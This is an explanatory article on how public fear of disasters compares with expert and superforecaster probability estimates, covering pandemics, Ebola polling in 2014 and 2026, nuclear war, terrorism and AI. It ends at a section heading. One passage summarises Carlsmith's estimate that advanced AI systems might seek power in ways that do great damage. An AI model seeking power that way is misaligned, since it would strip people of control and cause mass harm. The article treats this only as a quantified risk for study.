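# Public fear and expert estimates of catastrophic risk: Ebola, terrorism, pandemics, nuclear war and AI

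## What is being compared when public fear is set against expert estimates?

Risk perception is how likely and how bad people without special training judge a danger to be, and how much it troubles them. Risk assessment is specialists' attempt to put figures on the same danger. The two often differ for very large disasters such as pandemics, terrorist attacks and nuclear war. They now also differ for artificial intelligence (AI), which some researchers think could kill on a comparable scale through deliberate misuse, failures in systems that depend on it, or loss of human control.

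The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) lists four common meanings of "risk": the hazard itself, the likelihood of an event, its consequences, and likelihood and consequences together. A poll about fear and a specialist's estimate of probability can therefore both be called measures of risk but have very little to do with each other, so comparing them can be misleading.

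### Four measures

Surveys of public opinion mostly ask about one of four things: worry, perceived probability, perceived severity, or priority for government action. Worry is an emotion. The World Risk Poll, a global survey, asks about it directly, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Thirty-four per cent of people worldwide worry about serious harm* takes its title from the share who were very worried about severe weather. Perceived probability is how likely a person thinks an event is within some period, and perceived severity is how much harm they expect if it happens. Priority for government action is how much public money or effort they want devoted to the threat ahead of other uses.

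Ruth, an invented respondent, lives in London and takes the Underground to work. A pollster asks her about four events that could happen in the next ten years.

| Event | Worry (0–10) | Chance in ten years | Deaths if it happens | Rank for extra public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood killing at least 10 people in Britain | 2 | 60% | 20 | 3 |
| Terrorist attack killing at least 10 people in Britain | 8 | 40% | 40 | 4 |
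| Pandemic killing at least 1 million worldwide | 4 | 20% | 5 million | 1 |
| Nuclear war | 5 | 1% | 100 million | 2 |

Ruth worries most about terrorism, thinks a flood is the most likely disaster, expects a nuclear war would kill the most people, and wants new money to go to pandemics first. These answers are consistent. She worries about terrorism because she stands on a crowded platform twice a day and can picture a bomb there, but she ranks it last for new money because she thinks the police already have enough. She ranks pandemics ahead of nuclear war because she believes a government can buy vaccine factories more easily than it can persuade a foreign power not to go to war. A newspaper could truthfully report that Ruth fears terrorism more than nuclear war, or that she wants the government to put new money into preventing nuclear war before terrorism.

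Her answers may still be wrong, but an expert who wants to correct her has to choose which one to correct, and evidence can test the 40% in a way that it can't test the 8 out of 10.

Experienced forecasters also separate how likely a threat is from how much funding it should get. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Hadshar reports, in a summary written with the institute, that the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. They still gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among such threats.

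Studies of ordinary respondents also find that feelings about a risk are only loosely related to estimates of it. Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found only a weak correlation between worry and perceived risk, even when both questions concerned the same hazard. In a pilot for *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?*, the correlation between people's reasoned estimates of their cancer risk and their feelings about it was 0.31 at one point and 0.45 at another, which means that each measure accounts for about a tenth to a fifth of the variation in the other.

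Surveys during the Covid-19 pandemic differ on how worry relates to perceived risk. In *Risk perceptions of COVID-19 in Beijing*, worry rose steeply with the disease's perceived impact on individuals but fell very slightly as the perceived probability of infection rose. *The changing nature of worry about COVID-19 among the English public*, which pools 73 surveys, reports that worry rose strongly with perceived risk to oneself. The two results are not directly comparable, because the Beijing analysis held people's other perceptions constant, including impact, while the English one adjusted only for personal and clinical characteristics. The English data also show no association between worry and approval of the government's measures, so worry alone did not indicate what people thought of the policy.

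Researchers disagree about what makes people want action. Sjöberg (1999), in *Consequences of perceived risk*, found that ratings of risk followed probability, so that some people rated the risk of catching a cold as high as the risk of getting AIDS, while demand for risk reduction followed severity. But in *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, a survey of 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts, worry and probability explained most of the differences in desire for action. Because these findings conflict, we can't safely infer what people want their government to do from how likely they think a disaster is.

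*Why Do We Worry When Scientists Say There Is No Risk?* argues that perceived risk can change with a threat's salience, even when the probability and severity of the harm stay the same. Salience is how readily a threat comes to mind and how much attention it gets at a given time. A poll taken in the week of an outbreak therefore reflects the disease's salience that week as well as the danger it poses.

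### Expected loss and heavy tails

Specialists usually combine probability and severity. In a review of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2009) gives the standard definition of risk as probability multiplied by magnitude, which is the expected loss. For Ruth's pandemic, this is 20% of 5 million, or 1 million deaths. For her nuclear war, it is 1% of 100 million, also 1 million. Her terrorist attack comes to 16 deaths and her flood to 12. Expected loss is an average over possible futures rather than a forecast of any one of them. In Ruth's table, a nuclear war either kills 100 million people or does not happen.

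For simplicity, the table gives each event a single death toll, but a real pandemic might kill ten thousand people or fifty million. Tail risk is the chance of outcomes far worse than usual. When a few very large events account for much of the total loss, losses follow a heavy-tailed distribution.

A worked case shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that every event of some kind causes a loss of at least *m*, and that losses above *m* follow a power law with exponent 1.2. The share of events with a loss of *x* or more is then

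(x/m)^(−1.2).

Events become about 16 times rarer with each tenfold increase in size. The share of events at least 1,000 times the minimum size is 1000^(−1.2) = 10^(−3.6) ≈ 0.00025, or about 1 in 4,000.

To find how much of the loss those events carry, weight each event by its size. The density of events at size *x* is 1.2 · m^1.2 · x^(−2.2). Multiplying by *x* and adding up everything from *x* to infinity gives 6 · m^1.2 · x^(−0.2). Starting the sum at the minimum, *x = m*, gives the expected loss per event, 6*m*. The share that comes from events of size *x* or more is the first quantity divided by the second:

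(x/m)^(−0.2).

At 1,000 times the minimum this is 1000^(−0.2) = 10^(−0.6) ≈ 0.25. One event in 4,000 carries a quarter of the expected loss.

Suppose a historian has records of 100 such events. The chance that none of them reached 1,000 times the minimum is about 97.5%. Across many such sets of records with no event that large, the average is about 4.5*m*, a quarter below the true figure of 6*m*. If the 100 include one event of exactly 1,000*m*, the average rises to about 14.5*m*, more than twice the true figure. A low death toll so far is therefore weak evidence about a heavy-tailed threat, and so is an average that includes the worst case on record.

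War is a plausible example of this pattern. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* fits a power law to the intensity of 119 wars between 1816 and 1980, measured as battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries that fought. The fitted exponent of 1.80 is for the density. The exponent used above and in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) is lower by one, so the comparable figure for wars is 0.8. When this exponent is below 1, the sum that gave 6*m* is infinite, and the average over one set of wars is a poor guide to the average over another.

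No disaster can kill more people than are alive, so the distribution of deaths has an upper limit. In the worked case, with a minimum of 1,000 deaths, a ceiling of 8 billion only lowers the share of expected loss from events above 1,000 times the minimum from 25% to about 22%. The exponent matters far more. If it is 1.5 instead of 1.2, the share without a ceiling is only 3%, and a short record of mostly small events may not be enough to distinguish the two exponents. A wide range of sizes also doesn't always follow a power law. Forest fires range over six orders of magnitude, but very large ones may be rarer than a power law implies.

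### Where expert numbers come from

Because the record can mislead, it matters a lot how an expert reached a figure. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed dozens of published estimates of existential hazards (threats of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation). Most of the methods they describe are forms of extrapolation, causal modelling or judgement.

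Extrapolation projects the frequency of past events forward. It works best for threats with a long record, such as disease outbreaks, conventional terrorism and asteroid impacts. Where only smaller events have happened, researchers assume a shape for the distribution and use it to estimate the chance of a larger one. Some have used a power law for deaths from bioterrorism, and others an exponential curve for influenza pandemics, which makes very large events much less likely. The estimate depends heavily on which curve they choose. Short records can also miss rare events. An event with a true chance of 0.4% a year will be missing from a century of data about two times in three, and no record can include human extinction.

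A causal model breaks a disaster into steps and multiplies the probability of each step, given the ones before. This suits threats with few or no precedents but a fairly clear route to disaster. Martin Hellman multiplied four such probabilities to estimate the chance of a nuclear war growing out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to Hadshar's summary, Joe Carlsmith used a similar method for AI. He assigned a 65% probability to advanced AI systems that can plan strategically becoming feasible by 2070, 80% to strong incentives to build and deploy them, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 65% to some of them then seeking power in ways that do great damage. The product is about 14%.

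The model's arithmetic is transparent, but its inputs may be guesses. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the risk that laboratory work on influenza starts a pandemic, which differ by more than seven orders of magnitude even though both used the same simple model. A model can also leave out a route to catastrophe. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the second phase of the US nuclear study, states that a reliable analysis must in principle cover every path to the outcome, which is very hard to do for nuclear war and AI.

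Structured judgement means asking informed people for probabilities under rules that limit bias. In the Delphi technique, panellists answer, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons, and answer again. Forecasting tournaments add teams, written arguments and rewards for accuracy. Structured judgement can be used for any threat, and it may be the only method available for unprecedented ones. Every AI source in the 2020 review relied at least partly on opinion. History is of limited help with nuclear war because the only direct evidence is the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, assessments of its likelihood rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty.

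"Experts estimate" can refer to a count of how often terrorist bombings happen or to a considered opinion about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Considered opinion still deserves some attention. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 short-range questions from the 2022 tournament, and that both groups clearly beat educated members of the public.

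### Thresholds and time spans

Whatever the method, a probability means little until two blanks are filled in: how much harm counts, and by when. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, argues that nobody can state the probability of a global catastrophe without accounting for its severity. An informal poll at an Oxford conference shows why. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for the chance of various disasters before 2100 at three levels of harm. The median answers included these:

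| Threat | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The natural pandemic was rated six times as likely as the AI disaster to kill a million people. At a billion deaths the two were rated equally likely, and at extinction AI was rated a hundred times as likely. The sample was small and self-selected, and the authors advised caution, but a similar reversal appears in the more careful tournament of 2022. Superforecasters there gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100, and AI 2.13%. For extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, they gave AI 0.38% and nuclear war 0.074%.

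The threshold for a "catastrophe" varies especially widely. The tournament defined it as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive, about 800 million today, die within five years. An older definition, quoted in Baum's 2009 review, started at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Governments use far lower thresholds. Britain's National Risk Register is the Cabinet Office's public list of threats to the country. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* associates the "catastrophic" category in an earlier edition with more than 1,000 deaths. Pandemics were in that same category, and the Cabinet Office has described a pandemic scenario with up to 840,000 deaths.

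Comparisons are just as misleading when they ignore time spans. The superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. If commentators left out the dates, one could cite the superforecasters' estimate as 1 in 10,000 and another could cite it as about 1 in 50.

Even a single official chart can mix time periods. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials judge the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years but of malicious threats over two, because those threats change faster. So a pandemic and a terrorist attack can share a likelihood band without being equally likely over the same period. If the yearly chance is constant, a probability *p* over two years becomes 1 − (1 − p)^2.5 over five, so a 5% chance of an attack over two years is about 12% over five.

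Public and expert estimates can be compared only if they refer to the same threshold and date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked whether AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The public gave a probability of 35%, lower than the median AI expert's 62% and the median superforecaster's 70%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by the same year, the experts' median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Comparing the public's 35% with the experts' 5% would wrongly suggest that the public is more alarmed, because the two figures answer different questions. Even when the question is the same, answers can depend on the elicitation format, the form in which a survey asks for a probability. People can give very different answers when they fill in a percentage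 and when they complete "1 in X".

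## How do the public and experts rank the same threats?

### What Americans are afraid of

Chapman University in California has surveyed Americans about their fears every year since 2014, except in 2020. Respondents rate how afraid they are of each danger on a long list, and Chapman ranks the dangers by the share who answer "afraid" or "very afraid". The survey therefore measures worry rather than perceived probability. Chapman's *What are Americans really afraid of?* (2025) gives the usual sample as 1,000 to 1,200 adults and the margin of error as 3.5 to 4 percentage points. The polling firm SSRS finds the respondents through a probability panel, whose members it selects at random.

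The 2025 figures below come from Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025), which has 67 entries. The 2026 figures come from カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), a Japanese article on the results that Chapman released in October. The 2026 survey questioned 1,221 adults online in April.

| Fear | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US involvement in another world war | 55.3% (6th) | 58.0% (2nd) |
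| Russia using nuclear weapons | 53.7% (8th) | not in top ten |
| Biological warfare | 52.3% (12th) | 48.2% (9th) |
| Terrorist attack | 49.9% (15th) | 47.3% (10th) |
| AI replacing people in the workforce | 49.2% (17th) | not in top ten |
| New pandemic or major epidemic | 45.2% (25th) | not in top ten |
| AI harming the political process | not on the list | 51.9% (3rd) |
| AI hurting the economy | not on the list | 49.7% (7th) |

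Corrupt government officials came first in both years, with 69.1% and then 61.1%.

AI entered the top ten in 2026 at least partly because Chapman asked more about it. The 2025 list had only one AI item, the loss of jobs. The 2026 survey also covered harm to politics, the economy, the environment and personal relationships, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). None of these items involves AI killing people. Many other fears also declined, so the 49.2% who feared AI's effect on jobs in 2025 would have placed that item eighth in 2026.

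That decline also makes the other changes in rank misleading. Biological warfare and terrorist attacks both climbed into the top ten even though fewer people said they feared them. Fear of a world war jumped to second place mainly because fear of economic collapse and fear of a loved one's serious illness each fell by more than 7 points. It rose by only 2.7 points itself, and given Chapman's usual margins of error, a change of less than about 5 points between two surveys could be chance. Christopher Bader, the sociologist who founded the survey, thinks the conflict with Iran may have made people more afraid of a world war. He may be right, but the jump in rank is weak evidence for it.

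Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting*, concludes from the 2026 list that people fear AI more than a terminal diagnosis in the family. The list's figures are 51.9% for AI harming politics and 51.8% for a loved one becoming seriously ill, a difference of about one person in a sample of 1,221.

Small changes in wording can change how many people report a fear. The 2025 list includes both "terrorist attack", which 49.9% feared, and "terrorism", which 42.0% feared. It has no single entry for nuclear war, only separate ones for the use of nuclear weapons by Russia, North Korea (49.8%) and Iran (48.0%). Slightly more people feared sharks (35.2%) than a devastating earthquake (33.0%), which probably doesn't mean they thought sharks were more likely to kill them.

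### What Britons think could end humanity

Two British surveys come closer to the question experts answer, because they are about causes of human extinction. In 2023 the polling company YouGov showed people a list of threats and let them pick up to three as the most likely causes. The following summer Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, gave people no list and asked them to write down the three things they thought most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. It recruited respondents through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, and had 1,452 usable replies. A language model sorted the answers into categories, staff checked the sorting, and the researchers weighted the results to match the British adult population.

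| Cause of extinction | YouGov list, 2023 | Free text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemics | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 20% | 25% |
| AI | 17% | 9% |

The public and experts rank the threats in a similar order, except that nuclear war and climate change swap places at the top. Much of that difference comes from how Rethink Priorities categorised the answers. It counted "nuclear weapons or WMDs" separately from war in general, so someone who wrote "World War Three" was not included in the 42% for nuclear weapons or WMDs. When it combined the two categories, 75% of people had named war or weapons of mass destruction, compared with 65% who had named climate change or other environmental problems.

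AI's lower share is harder to explain. It scored about half as much in the free-text survey as in YouGov's, though we would expect most threats to score higher there, because people who wrote their own answers nearly always gave three, while YouGov's respondents picked about two on average. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, got similar results when it asked for free-text answers, with about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents naming AI.

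Men and people with more education were more likely to name nuclear weapons, and older people were less likely to name climate change. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI. The researchers couldn't explain this, but suggested that Reform voters may have had a choice left for AI because so few of them named climate change.

These percentages show how many people put each threat in their top three causes of extinction, not how likely they think it is. People can name three causes whether they think extinction is almost impossible or expect it within decades. A threat that everybody ranked fourth would score zero, even if they all thought it nearly as likely as the third. The surveys are also two or three years old, which matters most for AI. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73%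 of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

### What experts and superforecasters said in 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, experts and superforecasters answered the same questions about several threats. Most of the experts worked in university departments, research laboratories and think tanks. Two analysts classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Some of those they accepted were domain experts, who specialized in one threat such as AI or nuclear war, and others studied existential risk in general. All the experts were volunteers, so their answers may not represent their fields.

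*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the debate worked. Participants first made their own forecasts on 59 questions. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups, where they could discuss the questions and revise their answers. Next, they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate and revision. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the whole process.

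It is difficult to pay people for accuracy when the outcome won't be known until 2100, so the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. They paid bonuses to people who did this accurately and also wrote persuasive arguments. The method, called reciprocal scoring, assumes that someone who can predict what other careful forecasters will conclude is probably a careful forecaster too. That is plausible for short-range questions, but nobody knows whether it works over 80 years.

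Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Superforecasters ranked nuclear war as the most likely cause of a catastrophe at 4%, followed by AI at 2.13% and biological threats at 1.8%, including 0.8% for engineered pathogens. AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, more than five times the superforecasters' estimate.

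Experts and superforecasters both rated AI as more likely than nuclear war to cause human extinction. The experts' median estimates were 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' were 0.38% and 0.074%. The experts' estimates were seven to eight times as high, but the two groups had similar ratios of AI risk to nuclear risk, about 5.5 for the experts and 5.1 for the superforecasters.

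The experts' ranking compares estimates from different groups, each judging its own subject. The 3% comes from AI specialists and the 0.55% from nuclear specialists. If the people most worried about a threat tend to work on it, each figure will be too high, possibly by different amounts. The superforecasters' ranking is easier to interpret because they judged every threat themselves.

The order of the threats below AI is less settled. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord had ranked those two the other way round. He guessed that the risk over the century to 2120 was 1 in 10 for AI, about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. His figures are for existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent collapse of civilisation as well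 as extinction, but this broader definition would not obviously raise the estimate for pandemics more than the one for nuclear war.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of debate. Some participants, replying to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, blamed the format, in which they debated through written comment threads with team-mates they mostly knew only by username. Feedback could take more than a week to arrive, and one participant had forgotten the question by then.

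All these medians come from forecasts that closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

### A percentage or "1 in X"

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates who were neither experts nor superforecasters. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. On these figures, they were slightly less pessimistic than the experts and much more pessimistic than the superforecasters.

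The institute then surveyed the same sample again, using a different question format. It showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction by 2100. The median answer was 1 in 15 million, and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

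The estimate for extinction fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. Neither answer is a reliable measure of what these people believed. At 1 in 15 million, humanity is less likely to die out this century than a given baby is to become president, and few people can have held that opinion before the survey mentioned presidents and lightning. The 5% answer is also unreliable, because people answering in percentages tend to use whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% or 2% without meaning a chance as high as 1 in 50.

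The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which one lowered the answers. Readers of the announcement suggested testing them separately. One group would see the rare events written as percentages, such as 0.00001% for the newborn president. Another would answer in "1 in X" after seeing only everyday examples, such as the roll of a die. Low answers from the first group would mean the examples were mostly responsible, while low answers from the second would mean the format was.

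It also matters whether experts are susceptible to the same effect. A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, thought they were less susceptible, because most had already thought about the subject and superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. That seems reasonable, but a smaller effect could still be large. If the factor by which the change of format lowered superforecasters' answers were only a thousandth of the public's, it would still be 750, and their 1% estimate of the chance of extinction would become about 1 in 75,000.

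Answers in percentages can also vary widely. In an earlier American survey, Rethink Priorities asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. From the same replies, a journalist could report that the typical American sees almost no risk, or that half of Americans see at least a 15% chance of extinction. Some of the high answers may reflect uncertainty more than alarm, since 50% is a natural answer for someone who has no idea.

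The median of 15% is also more than seven times the 2% from the tournament's college graduates. The samples differed, and the surrounding questions may have too, but such a large gap makes it hard to speak of "the public's estimate" of the risk of extinction from AI.

### Which comparisons hold up

Relative judgements are more stable than absolute ones. This is easiest to see by dividing each group's median for extinction caused by AI by its median for extinction from any cause:

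| Group and format | Any cause | AI | AI as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 6% | 3% | 50% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% | 38% |
| College graduates, percentage | 5% | 2% | 40% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million | 50% |

Estimates of total extinction risk range from 6% to 1 in 15 million, but AI's share of the total is always between 38% and 50%. Each share is a ratio of two medians, which is not the same as the share a typical respondent would give, and the AI estimate could not logically exceed the total. Still, the shares could have differed much more. The public's share could have been 1%, for example, if people thought of extinction by AI as science fiction.

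The tournament provides another reason to trust relative judgements more than absolute ones. People who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and biological threats, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Part of each person's estimate therefore seems to reflect their general pessimism or how they use a probability scale, and comparing their answers for two threats removes much of that effect.

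In the British surveys, the public named AI less often than nuclear war or pandemics, while experts ranked it first of the three. But when the tournament's organisers asked American college graduates about AI directly, the graduates gave it about the same share of the total risk as superforecasters did. This suggests that AI ranked low in Britain more because it came to mind less readily than because people had considered it and judged it safe. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the samples come from different countries and college graduates are not the whole public.

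Nuclear war ranks above pandemics in both the surveys and the tournament, at least for the worst outcomes, although they measured different things. Nuclear weapons ranked above pandemics in both British surveys, and more Americans feared a Russian nuclear attack than a new pandemic in 2025. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than a biological threat to cause a global catastrophe. Terrorism can't be placed in the same ranking because the Chapman survey measures only how many people fear it, and the tournament's medians include no separate figure for it.

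Absolute levels are much less reliable. The college graduates' 5% estimate of the chance of extinction is five times the superforecasters' 1%, but their other estimate, 1 in 15 million, is 150,000 times lower than the superforecasters'. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether people overestimate or underestimate the risk. This problem is probably smaller for events that people consider fairly likely, because a percentage scale has plenty of room between 20% and 80% and very little below 1%. Public and expert answers are therefore easier to compare for smaller AI disasters than for extinction.

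## What do the Ebola outbreaks of 2014 and 2026 show about fear and pandemic risk?

Ebola is a viral disease that spreads through contact with the bodily fluids of sick people and kills about half of those who catch it. Pollsters asked Americans about it repeatedly during the West African outbreak of 2014, and again in 2026 when a large outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Specialists also have a good understanding of how it spreads, so we can compare fear with risk more closely for Ebola than for most threats.

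### Two outbreaks

The West African outbreak infected more than 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000. Very few of them were in the United States. In late September 2014, doctors in Dallas diagnosed Ebola in Thomas Eric Duncan, a visitor from Liberia. He died in October. Two nurses who had treated him caught the virus, and a doctor who had worked in Guinea fell ill after returning to New York. All three recovered. American hospitals also treated a few patients whom the government or aid groups had flown home from West Africa.

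The 2026 outbreak involves Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine. The DRC and Uganda declared outbreaks on 15 May, and by 2 June there were 378 confirmed cases. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 5,794 in the DRC by 26 August. A later update with the same title reported 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or CDC (2026), ranks the 2026 outbreak as the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record. It may be closer in size to the largest, in West Africa, than the totals suggest, because the West African total of 28,000 includes probable and suspected cases. Laboratories confirmed only about 15,200 of those, and the current count for the DRC includes only confirmed cases.

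By 18 November the virus had also infected people in Uganda, Kenya, Nigeria and France, but nobody had been diagnosed in the United States. CDC's *Risk to the U.S. Population from the 2026 Ebola Disease Outbreak* (2026) had rated the risk to Americans as low for the three months from 5 June, because transmission inside the country was extremely unlikely, though any infection would be serious. CDC still described the risk as low in November, when the outbreak was about 30 times larger than in early June.

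### A question that pollsters asked twice

In October 2014, Economist/YouGov (2014) asked 1,000 Americans how worried they were about experiencing Ebola, considering both their risk of contracting it and how serious it is. Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 adult citizens a nearly identical question.

| Worry about experiencing Ebola | 18–20 October 2014 | 29 May–1 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 13% | 11% |
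| Somewhat worried | 31% | 20% |
| Not too worried | 34% | 38% |
| Not worried at all | 21% | 32% |

The share who were at least somewhat worried was 44% in 2014 and 31% in 2026. That 13-point difference is about twice what the two polls' margins of error could explain. The share who were very worried was nearly the same in both polls, but it had been 20% a week before the 2014 poll, according to YouGov's *Americans are less worried this week about contracting Ebola*. The size of the contrast therefore depends on which week of October 2014 we choose.

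The two polls were also taken at different stages of the outbreaks. The 2014 poll came three weeks after the Dallas diagnosis and within days of the second nurse's. The 2026 poll came two weeks after the outbreak was declared, when the DRC had only a few hundred confirmed cases. A poll from the summer of 2014 would be a better comparison with the 2026 poll.

Other questions are much harder to compare across the twelve years, because small differences in wording have large effects. The table below shows examples from a single month, October 2014. It draws on polls by Gallup (*One-Fifth of Americans Worry About Getting Ebola*), the Pew Research Center (2014), YouGov (2014), the health research organisation KFF (*Few Americans Expect a Widespread Ebola Outbreak Here*, 2014), and the Harvard School of Public Health with the survey company SSRS.

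| What the pollster asked about | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about getting Ebola | Gallup | 22% |
| Worry that you or your family will be exposed | Pew Research Center | 41% |
| Worry that you or a family member will catch it | KFF | 45% |
| Concern about a large US outbreak | Harvard/SSRS | 52% |
| Concern about a US epidemic | Economist/YouGov | 60% |
| Concern that the outbreak could spread to the US | YouGov | 80% |
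| Expecting a widespread US outbreak | KFF | 22% |

A writer could use these polls to argue that a fifth of Americans were worried or that four-fifths were. The two KFF results are especially informative because they come from the same poll, in which 45% worried about infection in their family but 73% thought Ebola would remain limited to a small number of US cases. At least 40% of the worried people therefore did not expect a widespread outbreak. They may have been reacting to how terrible the disease is, or to a small chance that it would spread widely after all.

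In 2026, 44% of Americans thought it very or somewhat likely that the outbreak "could spread to the United States". The 80% figure from 2014 measured concern rather than perceived likelihood, so comparing the two does not show that fear had halved. The CDC's assessment does not show that the 44% were wrong either, because it judged transmission within the country, and a respondent could reasonably count a single infected traveller as spread. Infected travellers did later reach Kenya.

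The same problem affects opinions of the government. In October 2014, 54% told Economist/YouGov that the United States was not doing enough to contain Ebola, and 18% didn't know. In late June 2026, KFF (2026) asked 1,321 adults whether their government was doing enough to prevent an outbreak at home: 38% said no, 23% said yes, and 39% were unsure. The large unsure group suggests that many people weren't following the story, but the two polls used different questions and methods.

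### Proximity, news and elections

The best evidence that nearby cases raise fear comes from questions that pollsters asked more than once in 2014. The share of Americans who considered Ebola a major threat to the United States rose from 13% in mid-September to 27% after the Dallas diagnosis, according to Thompson's *Americans increasingly anxious about Ebola* (2014). Medical Xpress' *Poll finds many in US lack knowledge about Ebola and its transmission* (2014) reports that Harvard researchers found 39% were concerned about a large US outbreak in August and 52% in October. YouGov's *Americans were much more worried about Ebola in 2014* adds that the share who were very concerned about an epidemic doubled after the first case.

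By November, Ebola ranked third when Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most urgent health problem. It was behind the cost of health care and access to it, but ahead of cancer and heart disease, each of which kills more than half a million Americans a year. In early October, Gallup had found that at least as many people worried about catching Ebola as had worried about catching H1N1 influenza at any point in 2009. The CDC estimates that H1N1 infected about 60 million Americans in its first year and killed about 12,500.

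The Dallas cases brought both a nearby threat and heavy news coverage, so these polls can't separate the effects of the two. Other polls suggest that people can become worried without a local outbreak. YouGov surveyed seven European countries in late October 2014 and the United States a few days later. The French and the Americans were the most worried about Ebola coming to their country, though nobody had caught the virus in France.

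News coverage can also make people distrust the coverage itself. In one week of October, the share of Americans who thought the media were making Ebola seem worse than it was rose from about 24% to 39%. The share who were very worried fell that week, but quarantines of Duncan's contacts were also ending without new cases, which was a good reason to worry less.

Elections may also have influenced public fear. Both outbreaks came in years with congressional midterms, and in 2014 many Republican candidates criticised President Obama's response. The Pew Research Center (2014) found that worry about exposure rose from 30% to 36% among Democrats in two weeks, while the gap between Republicans and Democrats grew from 3 points to 13. This implies that worry among Republicans rose from about 33% to 49%.

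In 2026 a Republican was president, and Democrats were more critical of the response. In KFF's June poll, 58% of Democrats said the government was not doing enough to prevent a US outbreak, while about four in ten Republicans were unsure. This reversal suggests that people judge an outbreak partly by whether they trust the president handling it. But the 2014 question was about worry, two weeks before an election, and the 2026 question was about the government's performance, four months before one, so we can't measure how much the campaigns contributed. Democrats, Republicans and independents did agree in October 2014 in supporting a major US role in West Africa.

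Ebola may also have received less attention in the United States in 2026 than in 2014 because evacuees went to Europe, but nobody has tested that explanation. In 2014 the first evacuated patients arrived in Atlanta in front of television cameras. In 2026 an American health worker who caught the virus in the DRC went to Germany, and six others with high-risk exposures went to Germany and Czechia.

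### What people knew

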